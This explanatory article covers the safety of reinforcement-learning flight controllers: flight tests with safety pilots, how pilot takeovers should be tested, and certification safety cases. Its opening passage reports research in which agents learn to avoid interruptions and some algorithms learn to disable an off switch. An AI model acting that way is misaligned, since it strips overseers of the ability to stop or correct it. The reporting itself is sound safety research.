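Interruptions during training could teach a policy to avoid whatever leads to them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wants the boxes fetched. A drone whose trainers take control whenever it flies near trees might likewise learn to take long detours.

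Interruptions affect some learning algorithms more than others. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that it can learn the original task despite interruptions if it still gets enough chances to explore. Sarsa, which learns from the action actually taken next, can be biased by interruptions unless designers modify it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested these algorithms in a small grid world with an off switch. Standard Sarsa and an evolutionary method learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning did not. These tasks were far simpler than flying, and a drone's policy can disable a switch only if its actions can affect the switch.

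For a drone, a more likely problem is that the policy learns to rely on the monitor. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents in simulation, with and without monitors. In one set of spacecraft-docking tests, agents trained with a monitor succeeded 92 percent of the time when it was on and 34 percent when it was off. Penalising the agents for each intervention made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. Training with a monitor can still be worthwhile. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the monitor and its penalty tripled one measure of error on a quadrotor task.

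If engineers freeze the weights before flight, takeovers in service cannot change the policy. Behaviors learned in training remain, though, and retraining the policy on flight records full of takeovers could add new ones. If a monitor was active during training, engineers should also test the frozen policy in simulation with the monitor off to find out how much the policy depends on it.

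## Flight tests of learned controllers with a pilot ready to take over

Test pilots have flown full-size aircraft with self-adjusting controllers since the 1960s, and with controllers based on reinforcement learning since 2022. A pilot on board could nearly always switch the new controller off. Engineers have learned a good deal from these flights about how such controllers go wrong, but much less about how well a takeover works, because few programmes were designed to test one.

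### The X-15 and NASA's F-15

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from the edge of space down into dense air. Its control surfaces had almost no effect at the edge of space, but in dense air a small deflection had a large one. No single set of gains, which determine how strongly a controller corrects errors, suited both conditions. The third X-15 therefore carried a controller that raised its own gains until the control surfaces began to quiver, then lowered them slightly. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) traces self-learning flight control back to this aircraft, although its controller learned only what gains to use.

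On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the X-15's controls during a climb. The nose drifted away from the direction of flight, and the pilot, Michael Adams, did not correct it. The aircraft entered a spin at about 230,000 feet and came out of it in an upside-down dive. Adams might still have recovered, but the controller's gains were too high for the thickening air, and the aircraft began to pitch violently up and down. This oscillation drove the actuators as fast as they could move, which kept the controller from lowering its gains. The X-15 broke up, killing Adams.

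Adams was already flying by hand, but his stick commands still passed through the self-adjusting inner loop, so manual control did not let him bypass the fault. A pilot who takes over a drone with a learned inner loop, such as Neuroflight's, would have the same problem.

According to Emami and colleagues, NASA's neural-network F-15 programme (1999 to 2009) increased its networks' influence in small steps. The first networks, trained before flight, only estimated how the aircraft would respond to its controls. By 2003 the networks were updating those estimates in the air, but the flight controls did not yet make full use of them. A learning network first added its own corrections to a conventional controller in the flights that began in 2006.

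The roll oscillations occurred on those flights. The engineers then changed the network's inputs, made its weights shrink slightly as it learned, and had it ignore small errors. All three changes restrained the learning and came before the better results of 2009.

### Pilot-induced oscillation and handling-qualities ratings

The F-15's oscillations involved the pilot as well as the network. In a pilot-induced oscillation, each correction takes effect too late and carries the aircraft past its target, so the pilot has to correct the other way. Suppose the stick commands a rate of roll, and the pilot asks for a rate proportional to the bank error φ as it was τ seconds ago:

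dφ/dt = −Kφ(t − τ)

K measures how strongly the pilot corrects, and τ is the total delay. The error dies away if Kτ is less than π/2 (about 1.57) and grows if Kτ is greater. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, K can be as high as 5.2 per second. If a slow controller adds another 0.2 seconds, the limit falls to 3.1. A pilot who corrects at 4 per second would fly the aircraft steadily with the shorter delay, but would rock it from side to side about every two seconds with the longer one.

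A learning controller can cause the same trouble without adding any delay. If it makes the aircraft roll 50% faster for the same stick movement, the effect is the same as raising K by 50%. The pilot then adjusts to the aircraft while the network is still adjusting to its errors, and the two may never settle. Freezing the weights prevents this. But a takeover remains a likely trigger, because a startled pilot tends to make large, urgent corrections just as the aircraft's response changes. The usual remedy is to ease off the stick.

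Test pilots use the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10, to rate how easily they can fly an aircraft. They first fly a task with fixed limits, such as holding a 20-degree bank to within 2 degrees, or 5 degrees at worst. A rating of 1 to 3 means the aircraft needs no improvement. A rating of 4 to 6 means the pilot can stay within the looser limits but has to work harder than they should, and 7 to 9 means the pilot can't do so with tolerable effort. A rating of 10 means the pilot cannot control the aircraft.

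The task flown matters because an oscillation that would appear in a precise landing may not appear in a gentle turn. Jansen and Kampen (2025) have begun to evaluate handling qualities for a learned controller in *Longitudinal Handling Qualities Evaluation for Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Flight Control*, but the flight programmes so far have concentrated on whether the controller can do its own job.

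### Learned agents on fighters

| Aircraft | What the new controller commanded | What the pilot got back | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2022–2023 | Manoeuvres | The F-16's own controls | No takeovers needed in the dogfights |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Manoeuvres | The Gripen's ordinary controls | Three flights completed |
| VENOM F-16, 2026 | Manoeuvres | The F-16's ordinary controls | Flights under AI control began in July |
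| Cessna Citation, 2022–2023 | Control surfaces, to achieve a set pitch or roll rate | A control yoke connected to the surfaces by cables | 7 of 36 trials missed the specification |

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. Its policies, which the Air Force calls agents, learned to dogfight in billions of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Early versions won all five simulated fights against human pilots, but Defense News (2024) reported that they had not yet been trained to follow safety rules.

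The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights with agents in the first half of December 2022. Two pilots on board switched between agents to compare them. The US military's research agency, DARPA (2023), reported no major problems, though the agents flew differently in some ways than they had in simulation.

In 2023 the agents fought practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots could disengage the agent independently but never needed to during the dogfights. Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, but Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights, so it is unclear how many flights Kohler's report of no takeovers covers.

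The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, a safety pilot would have had 1.1 seconds to prevent a collision, too little time to notice a mistake and decide what to do. The pilot therefore has to follow a rule chosen beforehand, such as disengaging the agent whenever it flies closer than a minimum distance.

Saab and the German company Helsing flew an agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Helsing trained it by reinforcement learning, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. Airframer reported that Centaur took full control for long-range combat and prompted the pilot to fire, with a safety pilot on standby. The Gripen E has one seat, so the same person had to respond to those prompts and watch for Centaur's mistakes.

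Accounts of the flights differ on whether Centaur controlled the Gripen E directly. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) describes the first two flights as taking place "via a simulator" and the third as having a pilot carry out Centaur's commands. If so, the pilot could have taken over just by ignoring those commands. Saab, which was in a better position to know, states in an announcement carried in ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) that the jet handed control to Centaur.

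A Saab executive told Janes that Centaur runs inside the Gripen's own systems, not on a separate computer. The US Air Force's VENOM programme is converting six F-16s in a different way. According to DARPA (2026), an added kit connects the agent to the flight controls without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. The VENOM pilot therefore returns to controls that F-16 pilots already know. Saab has the harder task of showing that Centaur cannot interfere with the software its pilot would fall back on.

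According to AFRL's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), VENOM pilots made check flights in June 2026 before an agent first took control in July. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the human pilot handled the take-off. DARPA's announcement omits the number of flights, the number of takeovers and how the agent was trained, so it adds little evidence about reinforcement learning.

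The F-16 and the Gripen are unstable without a computer. In all three programmes, conventional controllers could keep the jet stable while the agent chose the manoeuvres, and they were still available when the pilot took over.

### A Citation that learned in the air

The German Aerospace Center and TU Delft tested a learned inner loop on a Cessna Citation II business jet. The controller was not a neural network trained beforehand. It started each trial with no knowledge of the aircraft and worked out in flight how the jet responded, using the approximation

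Δxₜ₊₁ ≈ FΔxₜ + GΔδₜ

where Δx is the change in the aircraft's motion from one step to the next and Δδ is the change in the position of the control surfaces. F describes how the motion carries on by itself, and G describes the effect of the controls. The controller then used reinforcement learning to find movements that would follow a commanded pitch or roll rate with little effort.

In the early trials, the controller moved the elevator back and forth for 20 seconds to estimate F and G, then trained for 40 seconds with those estimates fixed. After that, it tried to follow automatic commands for another 40 seconds.

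In two of the first five trials, the elevator's effect in G had the wrong sign, so to make the nose rise faster, the controller moved the elevator in the direction that lowers it. The error grew, and the jet left its normal flight condition. Konatala and colleagues had checked the direction of the commands on the ground, but this check could not catch an error the controller learned in the air. They also lacked accurate models of the aircraft's sensors for their simulations, and they suspect sensor noise and delay contributed to the fault.

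*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results. Four of eight trials failed to meet the specification in November 2022, one of 13 in August 2023, and two of 15 in December 2023. Much of the improvement came after the researchers let the controller keep learning throughout a trial. Both December failures occurred when the pilots extended the flaps to 40 degrees and retracted them while the controller was flying. Extending them to 15 degrees did not cause a failure.

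The Citation's pilots had an unusually good way to take over. Weiser, Milz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft* that the pilots' controls stayed mechanically linked to the control surfaces, while the experimental controller acted through the autopilot's motors. Engineers could engage or disengage the controller from a laptop. A second laptop compared the controller's predictions with the aircraft's actual motion, so the engineers had a chance to notice bad learning before it became dangerous. The two trials with the wrong sign took place at about 3,600 metres, which left plenty of height for a recovery.

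A quadrotor test could use the same monitoring and safe height, but not the cables. The Citation trials also left out pilot commands, and Konatala and colleagues list handling qualities, engine failures and disturbances such as turbulence among the things they did not assess. TU Delft says the Citation can carry a side stick for the right-hand pilot, so researchers could use it to find out how a learned inner loop feels to fly.

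### Automated Caravans

Two companies have recently flown automated versions of the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine utility aeroplane. Joby's aircraft flew 3,199 miles across the United States between 7 and 14 September 2026 (Paul, 2026, *Autonomous airplane completes first cross-country flight*). It taxied, took off, landed and changed course around thunderstorms. Joby said the safety pilot on board did not help operate the aircraft (TechSpot, 2026, *Joby just flew a plane 3,199 miles across the US*). In October, Reliable Robotics began flights in Albuquerque with automated taxiing, take-off and landing (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*).

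These reports do not describe any flight-critical part of either aircraft as learned, so the flights are evidence that automation can handle a whole journey, but not that a neural network can do so safely.

### What a flight without a takeover proves

Flights in which the safety pilot never intervenes don't test the takeover path, and a small number of them provides only limited evidence about the controller. If a controller needs a takeover on a fraction p of its flights, the chance of completing n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 13 percent, the chance of completing 21 flights without a takeover is still 5 percent, so a clean record over 21 flights is compatible with a controller that needs a takeover on about one flight in eight.

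To show with 95 percent confidence that pilot takeovers fail less than once in 100 attempts, testers need about 300 successful takeovers in a row, under conditions like those expected in service.

Test flights carry a safety pilot partly to save the aircraft while engineers find faults in unproven software, so the pilot's presence does not show that the aircraft will need a manual mode in service. A delivery drone that later flies over empty land with a dependable fallback controller may not need one. A test pilot's success also does not show that an ordinary operator could take over.

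### Testing the takeover itself

Takeover tests could sensibly follow the order planned for VENOM. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force advances VENOM programme to test autonomous capabilities*, engineers planned first to check that the agent's commands could not exceed the jet's limits, then to have a test pilot override the agent in a simulator, and finally to test the modified aircraft on the ground.

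The table extends that order to a small quadrotor that normally flies 60 metres above the ground. The figures are illustrative, and each designer would have to set their own. The test flights take place at 100 metres over an empty field, with 40 metres treated as ground level.

| Stage | What the testers do | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Pilots take over 300 times, at random moments and with wind and sensor errors | Every takeover succeeds and loses less than 30 metres of height |
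| Ground, propellers removed | Operate every takeover switch, including while the policy's software is frozen | The right controller commands the motors within 0.1 seconds every time |
| Planned takeovers | Announce each takeover, starting from a hover and progressing to fast turns | Less than 10 metres lost; pilots rate a 20-degree bank task 3 or better |
| Induced faults | Falsify the position, delay sensor readings or freeze the policy's output, without telling the pilot when | Less than 30 metres lost; pilots rate the same task 6 or better |
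| Worst-case moments | Repeat the faults at top speed, at the steepest bank and just after the policy resumes control | The drone stays above 40 metres and no oscillation grows |

The simulator stage takes only ten hours, at two minutes for each of the 300 takeovers. Some of the pilots should be people who will do the job in service, including the slowest of them. The bank task should begin immediately after the takeover, when an oscillation is most likely.

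Takeovers tested at random moments may not include the worst cases, so the testers should also search for those. Konatala and colleagues had a program vary a simulated Citation's balance, inertia and response to its controls until it found the combination that the controller handled worst. A similar program could vary the moment of takeover, the pilot's delay and the type of fault to find the greatest loss of height.

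Tests with induced faults need safeguards that the pilot under test does not control. A second person should know which fault is coming and be able to remove it, and the drone should carry a parachute or motor cutoff in case both controllers fail. The test should trigger every alarm that the real fault would. Some faults are too dangerous to create on a crewed aircraft, but testers can instead make a harmless change that alters how it flies. Testers used the Citation's flaps this way, and extending them fully was enough to expose a weakness.

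After a failed test, the team should make the repair and then return to the simulator. They should also return to it after retraining the policy, even if the fallback controller has not changed, because the new policy may fly faster or bank more steeply, making recovery harder for the pilot. If the aircraft loses much more height in a real takeover than the simulator predicted, the team should correct the simulator and repeat all 300 runs before testing at the worst-case moments.

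## Making the safety case to a certification authority

A manufacturer that wants to sell an airliner, an air taxi or a large drone usually has to persuade an aviation authority that the whole design is safe. It does this with a safety case, a documented argument that links each danger to evidence. A pilot takeover path can strengthen the argument, but it cannot by itself bring a failure-prone learned controller up to the airliner standard, and the authority must also approve the path.

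### What an authority expects to see

The manufacturer starts by defining the system's intended function, which covers what it does and under what conditions. For a learned controller, this might be flying an undamaged drone between waypoints in winds of up to 10 metres per second, with a position estimate accurate to within a metre. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities also ask what the system should not be used for.

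Next, the manufacturer lists the ways the function could fail and ranks them by severity. The table gives the usual limits for large aeroplanes and the matching levels of rigour for software.

| Severity | Typical effect | Usual limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much more work, or discomfort and possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
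| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

One network can contribute to failures in several rows. The effect may be minor if the network stops in cruise and a fallback controller takes over smoothly, but catastrophic if the network pitches the aircraft down just before landing. The worst of these effects normally determines the software level. The design must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault.

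Authorities don't ordinarily accept a failure rate for software because a programming error, unlike wear in a pump, is present from the start and causes trouble whenever the right conditions arise. They therefore look at how the developers built and checked the program, usually under the DO-178C standard. At the standard's higher levels, developers trace each requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to confirm that every line has a purpose. For example, a requirement that the bank angle never exceed 35 degrees leads to a line of code that caps the command, and to a test in which a command of 50 degrees is reduced to 35.

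### Why a trained network fits badly

Developers could trace the few simple operations in PX4's experimental network to requirements. But the network's behaviour comes from 3,236 trained numbers, and nobody can say which requirement any one of them serves. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise exposes untested branches in an ordinary program, but it helps little here because a handful of inputs would run every line of a network this small and leave nearly all its behaviour unexamined.

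EASA acknowledges that developers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. The FAA attributes this difficulty to the systems gaining their abilities through learning rather than design.

Some people in the industry see less need for a new approach. Ford, quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. This is reasonable when tests can cover the behaviour well, but it is harder to apply to a policy that commands four motors from 15 continuously varying inputs, because any set of tests leaves gaps.

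Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because developers have no correct answers to check the policy against. A waypoint policy learns from a reward and simulated flights, whereas a supervised network trains on examples with known answers, and developers can hold some of these back to count its mistakes. The authority therefore needs evidence that the simulator is accurate and that training covered the conditions in the intended function.

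### EASA's levels and proposed rules

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority people keep. The first two columns below combine EASA's summary with mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest concept paper. The examples are illustrative.

| Level | Human authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI analyses information without dealing with a user or affecting a decision | Software sorts flight data in the background |
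| 1 | The AI assists, and a person makes every decision | A network suggests a course, and the pilot flies it |
| 2 | The AI acts, and a person can override it at any moment | A policy flies with a pilot ready to take over |
| 3A | The AI has full authority, and a remote person can step in when alerted | One supervisor looks after several delivery drones |
| 3B | No person is involved | A policy flies a drone that nobody can redirect |

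A button that engages a fallback controller might be enough to keep a system at Level 2, as long as the person can use it at any time.

At Level 3A, the safety case depends heavily on the alert, because the supervisor will not step in if the system fails to detect its own mistake. At Level 3B, the manufacturer cannot rely on a person to intervene. EASA's Guillaume Soudain said in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that this level would require "extremely powerful safety and security analyses" and an assessment of the ethics. According to mefby, the 2026 concept paper proposes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human monitor. That system is close to a runtime monitor, so the manufacturer would have to prove that the monitor is dependable, rather than the pilot.

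These levels do not yet have the force of detailed aviation rules. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning (which finds patterns in data without known answers) at Levels 1 and 2, and leave reinforcement learning for later. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still pending in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

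The concept paper covers more than the proposed rules, but it is still draft guidance. EASA (2026) released it in June as Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, and took comments until 12 August. A pilot's override might place a waypoint policy at Level 2, which the proposed rules cover, but the policy would still fall outside those rules because it is trained with reinforcement learning.

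Mefby also describes how EASA would make up for the missing traceability. Developers would define the conditions the system can handle, then show that the training data represents those conditions and that the system works throughout them. Manufacturers could also gather evidence from "shadow operations", in which the AI runs without controlling anything. For a flight policy, this evidence doesn't show how the policy's mistakes would build up, because a conventional controller is flying the aircraft and the policy receives only the states that controller produces.

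### The FAA's roadmap and the industry standard

The FAA released its roadmap for AI safety assurance in August 2024. Its guiding principles include using existing regulations as far as possible and separating "learned" AI from "learning" AI, according to slides from the FAA (2024). Learned AI stops changing before it enters service, while learning AI continues to change. A policy with frozen weights is learned AI, however it was trained, and the controller that learned in flight on the Cessna Citation is learning AI. In *Static vs. Dynamic*, the newsletter writer flyingforaliving interprets this separation to mean that the FAA will not certify learning AI yet, and perhaps not for years.

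The roadmap is a plan, and the FAA still handles projects case by case. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the agency intended to ask applicants to tell it early about any use of AI and to discuss a route to certification. A developer with a reinforcement-learning policy should do both before training ends, because the authority may want evidence from the training.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft since 2019. In August 2025, the slides for their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a German Aerospace Center (DLR) paper by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), still described the standard as forthcoming.

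| Document | Status in late 2026 | Learning methods | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance, March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | No; Issue 03 adds it |
| EASA's first proposed rules | Awaiting responses to comments in September | Supervised and unsupervised | No |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August | Machine learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge | Yes |
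| FAA roadmap | Published plan | Separates frozen systems from those that keep learning | Not expressly settled; case by case |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Described as forthcoming in August | Machine learning | Unclear |

### How far a pilot lowers the failure rate

Suppose a policy fails dangerously once in 10,000 flight hours and a pilot rescues the aircraft in nine cases out of ten. The accident rate is then

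10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per flight hour

If a learned policy fails once in 10,000 flight hours, its failure rate is 100,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure of an airliner, which is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. To meet the limit, whatever takes over from the policy can fail at most once in 100,000 demands, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹.

The sum also assumes that the policy and the fallback fail for unrelated reasons. If a fraction β of the policy's failures come from a fault that also disables the fallback, such as a false reading from a shared sensor, the accident rate is

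λ[β + (1 − β)p]

where λ is the policy's failure rate and p is the fallback's chance of failing for its own reasons. With β at just 1 percent, the rate rises to about 10⁻⁶ per hour. Improving the fallback barely helps, because even a perfect one would be disabled by the same sensor.

| Arrangement | Accidents per flight hour | Multiple of the 10⁻⁹ limit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 |
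| Pilot rescues nine cases in ten | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |
| Independent fallback fails once in 100,000 demands | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Same fallback, but 1 percent of policy failures disable it too | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| As above, with a pilot who can see the sensor is wrong and rescues nine in ten | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |

Even with an otherwise perfect fallback, the system would meet the target only if no more than one policy failure in 100,000 had a cause that also disabled the fallback. Separate sensors, power supplies and computers therefore matter more than fine-tuning the fallback.

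Flight testing alone cannot prove numbers this small. To show with 95 percent confidence that the policy fails less than once in 10,000 hours, testers need about 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure. For the fallback, they need about 300,000 successful takeovers in a row. Showing 10⁻⁹ per hour directly would take three billion hours without an accident, or about 340 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft. The authority also usually objects to failure rates for software, so the calculation is more useful for estimating how far the evidence falls short than for claiming that it meets the target.

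Drones can often be held to looser limits because nobody is on board. Suppose an authority would accept one death on the ground per million flight hours. If one crash in ten killed somebody, the policy and pilot together would just meet that limit. Over farmland, where perhaps one crash in 1,000 would kill somebody, the policy would meet the limit without the pilot.

### The pilot as fallback

A manufacturer can argue that the pilot will handle the policy's errors. This argument requires the least of the network, and the pilot may have information no sensor provides. But EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

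The manufacturer has to answer that question for each failure separately. If half of the policy's dangerous failures develop too quickly for a person to react, there would still be 5 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour with a pilot who handled all the others perfectly. No amount of training could then raise the average rescue rate to nine in ten.

If the pilot is the backup to an automatic fallback, the manufacturer cannot assume that the pilot's success rate from easier takeovers still applies. The pilot would take over only after two automatic controllers had failed, probably leaving the aircraft low, fast or damaged. A fallback that fails once in 10,000 demands and a pilot who rescues nine in ten of the remaining cases would reach 10⁻⁹ on paper, but the pilot may rescue fewer in those conditions.

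### A conventional controller with a runtime monitor

Developers can build the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller from ordinary software that they can trace to requirements, so the safety case depends less on the network. ARP4754A, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, allows one function to be at level A and another at level C if the two are independent and only the failure of both can cause a catastrophe. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for a few applications, such as reading runway signs. A flight policy is harder to assure than a sign reader, but level C is a much more realistic goal for it than level A.

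The monitor, switch and fallback together must fail no more than once in 100,000 demands. If the fallback accounts for half of that limit, the monitor can miss perhaps four failures in a million and the switch can stick once in a million. Proving that a monitor misses so few is difficult. *Science of Safe AI* points out that monitors are limited because they lack access to the true state of the world in flight.

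False alarms also add to the risk. A monitor that checks ten times a second and gives one false alarm per million checks would trigger the fallback needlessly 0.036 times an hour. If the fallback fails once in 100,000 of those times, the accident rate is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 360 times the limit, even if the policy never fails. Letting the healthy policy resume control would prevent many of these accidents, but the software would have to correctly identify the policy as healthy.

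For most learned controllers, this is still the most promising of the three arguments, provided a simple controller can recover the aircraft from any state the policy might put it in.

### Assurance of the network itself

The most ambitious argument is that the network is safe by itself. Safety Nets, the method Christensen and colleagues studied, provide a version of this argument for collision-avoidance systems, which advise pilots to climb, descend or turn when another aircraft gets too close.

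The planned ACAS X system works out the best advice for each situation in advance and stores it in a table. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a current flight-management computer has about half a gigabyte. Engineers can compress the table by training small neural networks to reproduce it, but the networks make some mistakes.

To build a Safety Net, the developers run the networks on every situation in the table. Wherever a network gives the wrong answer, they store the correct advice in a second, much smaller lookup table. In flight, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest one in the original table. If the smaller table has an entry for that situation, the software uses it. Otherwise, it uses the network's answer.

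Christensen and colleagues tested this on two simplified, open-source systems.

| Result | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks used | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Situations the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks and lookup table | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per answer on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

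Both systems would fit on current hardware and run far faster than the one answer per second that ACAS X requires. The lookup table takes up 99.4 percent of the vertical system's memory, and the researchers estimate that storing it more compactly would cut the total to about 20 MiB.

In its concept paper, EASA asks developers for a limit on how much worse a network might do on inputs it has not seen. Statistical limits are usually too loose to be useful. With a Safety Net, the authority does not need a statistical limit for the listed situations, because none of them are unseen and the error on them is zero. A poor network needs a bigger lookup table than a good one, but with the table in place it is just as correct on those situations.

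The guarantee applies only to the listed situations. For any situation between them, the software gives the answer for the nearest listed one, which may not be the best. An earlier version of the method, by other researchers, checked continuous regions instead of separate points, but only for a single pair of aircraft speeds. The systems in the new study are also much smaller than a real ACAS X. In the horizontal system, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Covering the full range of conditions would raise the number of situations to about 1.2 billion for each horizontal network and 130 million for each vertical one. A Safety Net also reproduces any bad advice in the original table.

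Checking every combination of inputs is far less practical for a waypoint policy. The 15 inputs to PX4's network describe 12 independent quantities, since three of the six numbers for orientation are redundant. Using 41 values for each quantity, as the horizontal system does for its angles, gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take some 700,000 years to check at a million per second. Using ten values for each would take only 12 days, but the bank angles checked would be 36 degrees apart, which is too coarse for flying.

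The designer also has no table of correct motor commands to check the network against. A conventional controller could supply one, but the designer would then have little reason to use the network unless it was smaller or faster. Safety Nets might suit a network that chooses among a few headings from three or four inputs, with a conventional inner loop to carry them out.

Other methods give weaker guarantees but apply more widely. Christensen and colleagues describe how the verification program Reluplex proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, although the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. For example, engineers could use such a tool to prove that a small policy never commands a sharp roll when the drone is level and close to its waypoint. This would rule out one kind of mistake, but it wouldn't show that the policy flies well.

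*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies "overarching properties" to a system at level A, the strictest level. This approach replaces detailed tracing with three broader claims: the specified behaviour is what people want, the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and anything else in the system is harmless. The last claim is the hardest to support for a network, because nobody can separate the weights that produce the specified behaviour from those that might do something else.

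### What a manual mode adds to the approval work

A manual mode needs its own requirements. The manufacturer has to specify how the aircraft should respond to the stick, how precisely a pilot must be able to fly it, which sensors can fail before the mode stops working, and what displays and training the pilot needs. It also has to provide evidence for each transition between the policy, the pilot and any fallback controller.

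The takeover path also creates failures that a design without one would not have. The table gives examples, and their severity would depend on the aircraft and where it was flying.

| New failure | Possible result | Evidence the authority might want |
|---|---|---|
| The policy keeps control after the pilot disconnects it | The pilot fights the policy | Tests of the switch with the policy's software frozen |
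| The pilot gets control without asking for it | Nobody flies the aircraft | Analysis of every signal that can trigger a takeover |
| The display shows the wrong controller | The pilot waits, or pushes a stick that does nothing | Tests that compare the display with the commands reaching the motors |
| The stick or link sends a false command | A healthy aircraft banks or dives | Limits on commands, and a safe response to bad data |
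| The takeover begins in a state the pilot can't handle | The rescue causes the crash | Takeovers at the highest speed and steepest bank |

The extra work of certifying a manual override depends greatly on whether the aircraft is already approved for manual flight. When a company adds a learned controller to a certified aeroplane and leaves the pilot's controls unchanged, it can build on the existing approval and concentrate on the transitions between the controller and the pilot. A new delivery drone has no such approval, so its manufacturer would need to prepare the whole safety case for a manual mode that might never be used on a delivery. For such a drone, a command that starts an automatic landing could provide much of the benefit with less work.

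### An automatic take-off with pilots aboard

A recent approval shows how a manufacturer can automate a critical manoeuvre and leave the crew in charge. At the end of November 2026, Embraer announced that Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, had certified an automatic take-off system for its E195-E2 airliner. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *Planes already fly themselves. Computers can help them take off now too* that this is the first approval of its kind for a commercial aircraft.

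A pilot still advances the throttle and keeps the aircraft straight on the runway. Embraer's automatic take-off system then controls pitch and bank while the nose rises and the aircraft begins to climb. Embraer expects that more consistent take-offs will let airlines carry more passengers or fuel from short runways. Air Data News' *Embraer nears certification of world's first automatic takeoff system* reported that in August ANAC was already working with the American and European authorities towards approval in their jurisdictions.

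This narrow function makes the human role easier to justify. The pilots are already attentive and handling some of the controls, and taking over means continuing a manoeuvre they know how to fly. Warwick reports in *Embraer Develops Training Plan To Support Automatic Takeoff Capability* that Embraer expects the training to be simple because the system imitates a manual take-off. But pilots can't recover from every failure. If the software pushed the nose down 15 metres above the runway, they might have a second or two to respond, so the system itself presumably has to make that failure extremely unlikely.

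It is unclear whether any of the take-off software is learned, so its approval is not a precedent for a neural network that flies an aircraft. Embraer does have approval for a system with neural networks, but it only warns pilots when the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway and cannot move the controls. ANAC's December 2025 special condition for the system classed it as Level 1 AI and covered networks with frozen weights. EASA certified the system in July 2026, according to Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026). If the networks are wrong, the pilots may get a false warning or none at all, but they are still flying the aircraft.
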